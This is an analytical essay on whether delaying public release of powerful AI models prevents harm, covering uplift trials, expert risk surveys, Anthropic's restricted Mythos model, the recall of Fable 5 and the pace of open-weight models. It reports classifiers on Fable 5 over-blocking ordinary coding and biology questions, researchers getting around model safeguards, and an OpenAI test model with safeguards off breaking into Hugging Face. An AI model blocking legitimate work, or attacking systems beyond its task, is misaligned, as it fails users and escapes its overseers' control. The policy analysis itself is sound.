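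The trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Waiting for that certainty meant that women elsewhere missed benefits they could have had in the meantime. However, an AI system that reads mammograms can't help anyone build a weapon, and a health service can adopt it while a company holds back a general-purpose model such as Mythos. The trial is therefore a much better argument against delaying medical tools than against delaying general-purpose models.

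Measuring activity can easily overstate the benefit of general-purpose models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan described their work in September 2026, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, and noted that downloads had not risen to match.

Besides writing code, making software involves deciding what is worth building, checking that it works and persuading people to use it. If AI speeds up only the writing, work piles up at the other stages. The public therefore probably loses less from a few months' delay in access to a better coding model than one might infer from the 180% figure. It would lose more if companies had already reorganized their work to use the extra code.

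In the laboratory trial, AI users similarly got further through the steps but didn't finish more often. A would-be attacker can also get stuck on the one step that AI doesn't make easier. This protection could disappear quickly if a new model solved that step, so harm may not rise gradually.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert estimates of the harm that AI will do over the next five years, which no trial can measure. The study used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who began the study, 214 completed every round.

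The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and then that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

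On average, these efforts lowered the expected severity of each risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell considerably for some of the worst risks:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
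| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts therefore thought ordinary measures could prevent roughly half of the catastrophes in some categories. But even with mitigation, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030.

It is tempting to combine these numbers. Without new measures, 18 of the risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Adding them up gives at least 180%, which is impossible. Someone who treated them as independent, each with a chance of exactly 10%, would get

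1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of reasoning. They did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and the risks are probably correlated, since the same race between companies could make several of them worse at once. The categories also overlap, so one AI-assisted biological attack might count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. If all 18 catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only as high as the chance of the most likely one.

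Estimates of how much mitigation helps are also less reliable than they look. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts whether any particular measure works, and they deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic" efforts short, so one expert may have imagined better filters and another a new international treaty. The largest reductions were among the highest risks, which also had the most room to fall.

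The estimated probabilities may well be too high in absolute terms. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks are probably more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than superforecasters do. Subject experts also overestimated uplift in the laboratory trial by more than superforecasters did. The 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks and the 0.3% estimate for an outbreak conflict less than they seem to, because the higher figure covers five years instead of one and includes a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody.

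The survey is most useful as evidence that people who study AI risks expect mitigation to be worthwhile. It can't show whether mitigation should come before access, because the experts did not compare taking the same measures before a release with taking them after.

### What trials miss

A trial that finds no harm can be a poor guide to what happens when millions of people get access. Suppose that one user in a million both wanted to cause a disaster and could do so only with AI's help. A trial that gave 77 people access would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of including such a person. The 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week would include about 700 of them.

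Trials with novices also leave out the people who may be most dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. Even a modest uplift could matter a great deal for a skilled team, since raising its chance of success from 40% to 60% would add 20 percentage points, while doubling a novice's chance from 1% to 2% would add only one. But there are far more novices, so it is unclear which group adds more to the total risk.

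The METR researcher thinks trials with experts are feasible but much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new, and the research needs closer supervision.

Some effects appear only when almost everyone has access. In a trial, a job applicant who uses AI may write a better letter than the other applicants and get the interview. If all of them use it, nobody gains an advantage and the employer has more letters to read. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders respond to each other, so a test of one person against a fixed target can't show who gains overall. People also need time to build tools around a new model and learn to use it well, so an eight-week trial may underestimate both the harm and the benefit.

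A staged release could fill part of this gap if the company chose at random which regions got a model first and then compared them. Fraud, for example, is common enough that a large increase should show up within months. But a criminal in one region can defraud people in another, which would make the comparison less reliable, and a catastrophe expected about once in 20 years would probably not happen during the test.

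## What happened when releases were held back, limited or recalled

AI companies have sometimes held back a finished model, limited who could use it or withdrawn it after release. Some of these cases give much better evidence than others of what would have happened without the restriction.

The first well-known case was GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two young researchers had already built a model of the same size in August. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the worry was reasonable, since OpenAI did not know what the model could do. The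 delay did the public little harm and probably prevented little misuse, so it is weak evidence about dangerous models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

*Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

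Anthropic said its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The restriction was therefore voluntary, and another company with an identical policy could have started selling the model in April.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools, so giving access to about 200 organizations was a very small start.

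### Many flaws found, few repaired

The partners soon found flaws faster than people could repair them. After about a month, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

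Outsiders can't see most of the partners' repairs, because companies often fix their own software without announcing it. Anthropic does publish figures for open-source software. It scanned more than 1,000 projects.

| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
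| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | About 18% | 12% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026) has a copy of the May figures for reports and repairs, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives those for September. The columns are not perfectly comparable because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

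Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts far fewer repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his analysis of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report. In November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered Anthropic. The 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger.

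The choice of count makes a large difference to the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. By the dashboard's count, maintainers repaired 208 more flaws in about the same period. The dashboard's count is probably the better measure, since a repair protects people whether or not the maintainer replied to an email. But it only protects those who install it, and neither count covers that. (VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which Cornelißen thinks explains its sharp tone, though he confirms its figures.)

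Even 629 repairs is a small number after seven months, partly because many of the reports were still new. Anthropic more than doubled its total number of reports between September and November, and finders conventionally give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw.

The main reason is a shortage of people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. The October service lets projects request a scan, which gets the reports out faster but moves the checking from Anthropic to volunteer maintainers.

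Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, received 45 of these reports. By early November he had gone through 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones. The rest were still undecided.

Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for the share of findings that are real seems hard to square with this, but it covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't think worth fixing. Almost two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through the outside review. Claude also tended to overstate how severe flaws were. In September, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

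### If Mythos Preview had gone on sale in April

Mowshowitz thinks that giving Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have caused chaos, because attackers would have gotten unknown ways into essentially all the world's software. The results make this plausible, since criminals with the same model could have found some of the 271 Firefox flaws before Mozilla fixed them. Mozilla could also have found the flaws after a public release, but Project Glasswing let it look first.

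The value of the head start depended on how fast each defender could act. In May, a serious open-source flaw took two weeks on average to repair. But by May 22, more than six weeks after the announcement, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The head start was probably valuable for large companies with their own security teams, but much less so for volunteers.

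In May, Anthropic released a security tool to its business customers, who used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had repaired 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's explanation is that businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and take more coordination. This suggests that defenders may gain more from help with repairs than from a better model for finding flaws. The comparison doesn't show that Mythos Preview should have been public, because the weaker model is also much less useful to an attacker.

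VulnCheck has linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks that used only two of them. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number of exploited flaws would also be low if the restriction had worked, since attackers didn't have the model and maintainers could repair some of the flaws before anyone published them.

Nobody has measured what the public lost. Programmers and scientists outside the program went without the model's other abilities until June 9, when Anthropic released a successor with safeguards. That was nine weeks after the April announcement and 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The hacking ability stayed restricted. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, so the decision to withhold a model has become a staged release.

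### The recall of Claude Fable 5

In June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Project Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Fable 5 came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. When they block a request, an older and weaker model answers it instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described these safeguards as robust enough for a general release and admitted that it had deliberately made them stricter than ideal.

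Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

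The government acted because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It used export controls, which limit sales of sensitive technology abroad, although the executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier relied on voluntary cooperation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet does not count as exporting it. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the export-control order.

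On June 26 the government allowed selected American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5 had been available for only about three of its first 22 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious use. The department can bring the controls back if Anthropic doesn't keep these promises.

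Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks over 99% of attempts to use the method that the Amazon researchers had reported.

The recall of Fable 5 probably prevented little harm. Anthropic tested whether other models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Several less capable models could, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which were already available. An attacker who used the reported method for the same purpose would therefore have gained little from access to Fable 5.

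But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and it had a strong commercial interest in the result. The test also covered only the flaws in the report, so it doesn't show what a determined attacker could have achieved with more time. Anthropic says that government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government's letter did not detail its concern, so its case is hard to judge.

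A less drastic response would have been to leave Fable 5 online while Anthropic trained the new classifier. Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases, because people can get around any company's safeguards. It does think the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

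The recall also hurt defenders. Project Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software to expect interruptions even if all their staff were American. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

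The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so unlike most limits on release, it also applied inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests the order may have delayed internal deployment too.

### Safeguards that blocked harmless work

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and about basic biology questions that the model would not answer.

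When Anthropic launched Fable 5, before the recall, it blocked almost all biology requests because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The same knowledge is often useful for medicine, so a classifier can't easily tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

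Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block as a way to avoid holding back the whole model for weeks or months. In August the company introduced a more precise classifier, which blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in its tests. People could ask about symptoms and laboratory results with far fewer interruptions, but the model was still not usable for professional drug development.

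This arrangement let programmers and writers use Fable 5 immediately, and put most of the burden on biologists, doctors and patients. It was probably better than a full delay for almost everyone. Even the biologists lost little compared with a delay, which would have kept Fable 5 from them too, and the older model still answered their questions. It is much harder to judge whether the block was broader than necessary, because Anthropic hasn't published how many people gave up on a question or whether the block stopped anyone dangerous.

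### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day the government partly restored Mythos 5. OpenAI had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities and, at the government's request, first released them to a small group of partners. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration approved customers case by case. The administration wanted to give American intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. The wider release followed in July.

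Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the limit as voluntary, unlike the order to Anthropic. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's model, so it may not have felt free to refuse. OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from businesses, ordinary users and the people who defend computer networks. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* reproduces this objection more fully.

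There is almost no public evidence on whether this wait did any good. Anthropic publishes a ledger for Project Glasswing, which lets outsiders such as Garrity dispute its results. There seems to be no similar record of what OpenAI's partners found or repaired, or of any threat the intelligence agencies identified. A few weeks' delay was a minor inconvenience for most people, but could have seriously disadvantaged a company whose competitor got approval first.

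### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's tests and involved a model that the public could not use. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test, as Willison explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. The same behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

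Withholding the model didn't prevent the break-in, and an earlier public release probably wouldn't have either, since OpenAI would presumably have run such a test before releasing the model. Better isolation of the test and closer monitoring might have prevented it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers both, along with misalignment during training and evaluation. The evidence is better here than in the other cases because the cause is known. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published its own investigation.

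Willison sees the incident as the strongest case so far that unequal access to AI models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face had to defend itself against a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. It might have been better prepared if it could have tested its systems with an equally capable model beforehand. But a public release would have given the same model to criminals, so the incident better supports giving early access to companies like Hugging Face, which store other people's models and data, than releasing such models to everyone.

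### Cryptography findings that the companies kept back

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also restricting access to discoveries their models had made, including some in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret.

Anthropic did publish part of its work. On November 30 it released four papers on *lattice cryptography*, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers, and one of them described a new attack. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) found that the attack does not break the American standards and advised organizations to keep adopting the newer systems.

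Other findings remain secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that they concern cryptography now in use. In response, American officials urged a faster switch to newer systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Their December 5 reply, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

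*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues for disclosing weaknesses carefully without slowing the research that finds them. She reasons that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American companies stop looking, someone else may find the next weakness and tell no one.

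This is a strong argument against a long pause in research by two companies, but a much weaker one against keeping a particular finding secret for a while, which Goldwasser's call for careful disclosure also allows. A published attack, like published model weights, cannot be taken back. Even if a rival will discover the same weakness in a year, banks and governments can use that year to replace the affected systems.

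But secrecy makes the replacement harder. Organizations have to decide how urgently to spend money on a problem nobody will describe to them, and outside cryptographers can't check whether the findings are correct or whether the same idea threatens the newer systems.

It is too early to know whether the secrecy has prevented any harm. If another group publishes the same weaknesses within weeks, the companies will have gained very little time. If nobody does, outsiders still won't know whether a hostile government has found them and kept them secret.

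## How much time a delay buys

When a company holds a model back, it keeps the model's abilities from attackers only until they can get the same abilities somewhere else. The delay therefore prevents misuse for whichever of these is shorter:

- the time the company holds the model back
- the time until another developer offers an equivalent that attackers can use

Suppose a company withholds a model for a year, and an equivalent model appears after five months. Withholding it for the remaining seven months does nothing to prevent misuse, and customers still go without it.

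Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as two models that made exceptionally large jumps in hacking ability that April. OpenAI was therefore at most 23 days behind Anthropic's announcement, which fits the claim that rivals will not wait.

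A 23-day lead is very short for competition between the companies. The short lead matters less for crime, because OpenAI can still monitor GPT-5.5's users and refuse their requests, and no open-weight model was that good at hacking in April.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure imitation lag by testing an open-weight model and looking up when a closed model first did equally well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

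These figures depend on when the lag is measured. It was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, but it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared.

Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, reported in October on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done somewhat better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. At its release, Kimi was therefore about five months behind in hacking, compared with two months in general ability.

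Some hacking skills also spread sooner than others. In July, AISI reported that an earlier Z.AI model, GLM-5.2, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. But when AISI had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so neither result shows how GLM-5.2 would do against a bank.

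Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. One likely reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

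There is much less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in biology too. The model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

The lag shows no clear trend. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, and four to seven months in mid-2026. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Anyone planning a delay should probably assume it will gain three to seven months.

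Most of these measurements count from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time when only its developer had it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model that made similar abilities available to everyone. GLM-5.3 was out by September 17, when an American government agency published its own tests of it. That was 163 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but 205 days after its staff began using it.

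If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview in April, other developers could have distilled it, which might have shortened the lag by an unknown amount.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For example, hospitals can replace old software and governments can stockpile protective equipment.

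Helen Toner, a policy researcher, thinks restrictions can provide such a buffer but can't keep a capability from criminals forever. A government can track the most powerful AI by watching the few companies with enough computers to build it. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, and the cost of building one keeps falling.

She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. A permanent ban on dangerous AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

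The cost of *using* AI is falling fast too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

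The fall is fastest at the beginning, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Over a six-month lag, the cost would fall by a factor of

√13 ≈ 3.6 at the average rate, or √75 ≈ 8.7 at the initial rate

An attack that required $10,000 worth of AI when it first became possible would require roughly $1,100 to $2,800 worth by the time an open-weight model could do it. This estimate is rough because the cost of answering test questions may fall faster than the cost of breaking into a network, which involves failed attempts and human work. Early prices may also include a premium that competition soon removes.

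The buffer can also run out in stages. At first, an attacker who wants to use a large open-weight model has to rent or buy powerful hardware, which costs money and may leave records. That barrier lasts until smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access, or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Forecasting doesn't require withholding anything from users. This also means that outsiders get no buffer from a secret model, because they don't know what to prepare for. Anthropic's public warning in April may therefore have been as valuable as its decision not to sell the model.

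*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely in June that open-weight models had already made the restriction pointless. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested by then, only matched closed models from February or earlier, and GLM-5.3 came out almost three months after Uren wrote.

The buffer is now over for hacking at the level of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.AI, but SaferAI's results for the earlier GLM-5.2 support this finding.

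Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. If AI advances very quickly, several dangers could arrive at once, and a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse. People have a lot of experience adapting to tools that criminals use, but none adapting to machines smarter than themselves.

### Why the same delay can leave a larger gap

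A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leading model is, because that also depends on how fast AI is improving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research. It measured the length of the hacking tasks that AI can do by how long they take a human expert. Since 2024 that length had doubled every 5.7 months, and open-weight models were 5.7 months behind. They could therefore do tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. In general,

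closed model's task length ÷ open model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the doubling time would be 2.85 months and the ratio would be 2², or 4.

There is some evidence of such an acceleration at Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that the models' scores on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

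The estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI may be learning faster than messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

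If the 1.9 figure is right, a six-week pause now holds back as much progress as a pause of more than 11 weeks would have before. Anthropic's training delay is then a bigger sacrifice than it appears from the number of weeks alone. But during the 14 days that Anthropic waits before using a new model for research, its existing models keep speeding up the work.

Faster progress also gives defenders with early access a larger advantage over attackers who use open-weight models, but it concentrates power further and makes the jump in capabilities larger when a delay ends.

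If Anthropic sped up and the developers of open-weight models didn't, their lag should get longer. AISI finds that the gap in hacking ability has stayed roughly the same, so those developers have probably sped up too.

### How fast defenders are working

A delay helps against hacking only if people fix software in the meantime. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

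That share has held steady at 1.4%, but the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, to about 1,400 so far in 2026. Most of the newly recorded flaws were presumably in the software all along, though, and finding them lets people fix them.

Criminals may not need new software flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that attacks on previously unknown flaws had not visibly increased, probably because old, unpatched ones were still profitable enough. An organization with outdated software may benefit more from installing last year's updates than from access to the newest AI model.

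Large companies can repair software quickly. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. But an emergency that month showed that writing a fix is only part of the work.

On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

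By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. Defenders had found the flaws first, and most sites seem to have escaped. But defenders had only days to act, so a lag of several months between AI models was little help at that point.

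A fix can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. Open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, when given such fixes for the Firefox browser, turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each new fix therefore gives attackers a chance to build an attack before users install it.

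Open-weight models as good as Mythos Preview have been available for some months, so researchers can now check whether they have caused damage. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued in October that there was little public evidence of any. He thinks that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the result would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". After the PHP emergency he largely stood by this view, but wrote that he was nervous about it and is not a security expert.

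His evidence is useful, but it doesn't show that the restriction was unnecessary. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, large companies had spent five months repairing their software. An open release in April would not have given them that time. A month or two is also a short time to notice break-ins, which victims may discover late or never report.

### How many flaws are left when attackers catch up

Suppose that defenders with early access to a model find 5,000 serious flaws at once. Attackers get an equally good model after six months, and until then nobody finds any more flaws. Then

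flaws left = 5,000 − (repairs per month × 6)

The table also shows what would happen with a lag of 12 months.

| Repairs per month | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,400 | 3,800 |
| 200 | 3,800 | 2,600 |
| 400 | 2,600 | 200 |
| 800 | 200 | 0 |

Doubling the rate of repair has the same effect as doubling the lag. How much either one helps depends on the starting point. Going from 100 repairs a month to 200 leaves 14% fewer flaws open after six months, while going from 400 to 800 leaves 92% fewer. Project Glasswing's open-source maintainers have repaired about 90 flaws a month, and at that rate even a year's head start would leave most of the flaws open.

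In reality, people keep finding new flaws. If they find 100 more each month,

flaws left = 5,000 + (100 − repairs per month) × months

With 100 repairs a month, 5,000 flaws remain however long the delay lasts. Raising the rate to 200 a month starts reducing that number immediately and leaves 4,400 after six months. A company or government that wants a delay to prevent harm should therefore pay for maintainers as well as restrict the model.

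The order of repairs matters too. If attackers would use only 1.4% of the 5,000 flaws, maintainers who knew which 70 those were could fix them all in about three weeks at the lowest rate in the table. Nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use, but a good guess is those in widely used software that anyone can reach over the internet. If maintainers fixed these first, a short delay could prevent much of the harm, as long as people installed the fixes. However, the 1.4% would probably rise if AI made it easier to exploit flaws that criminals now ignore.

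### Access spreads faster than adoption

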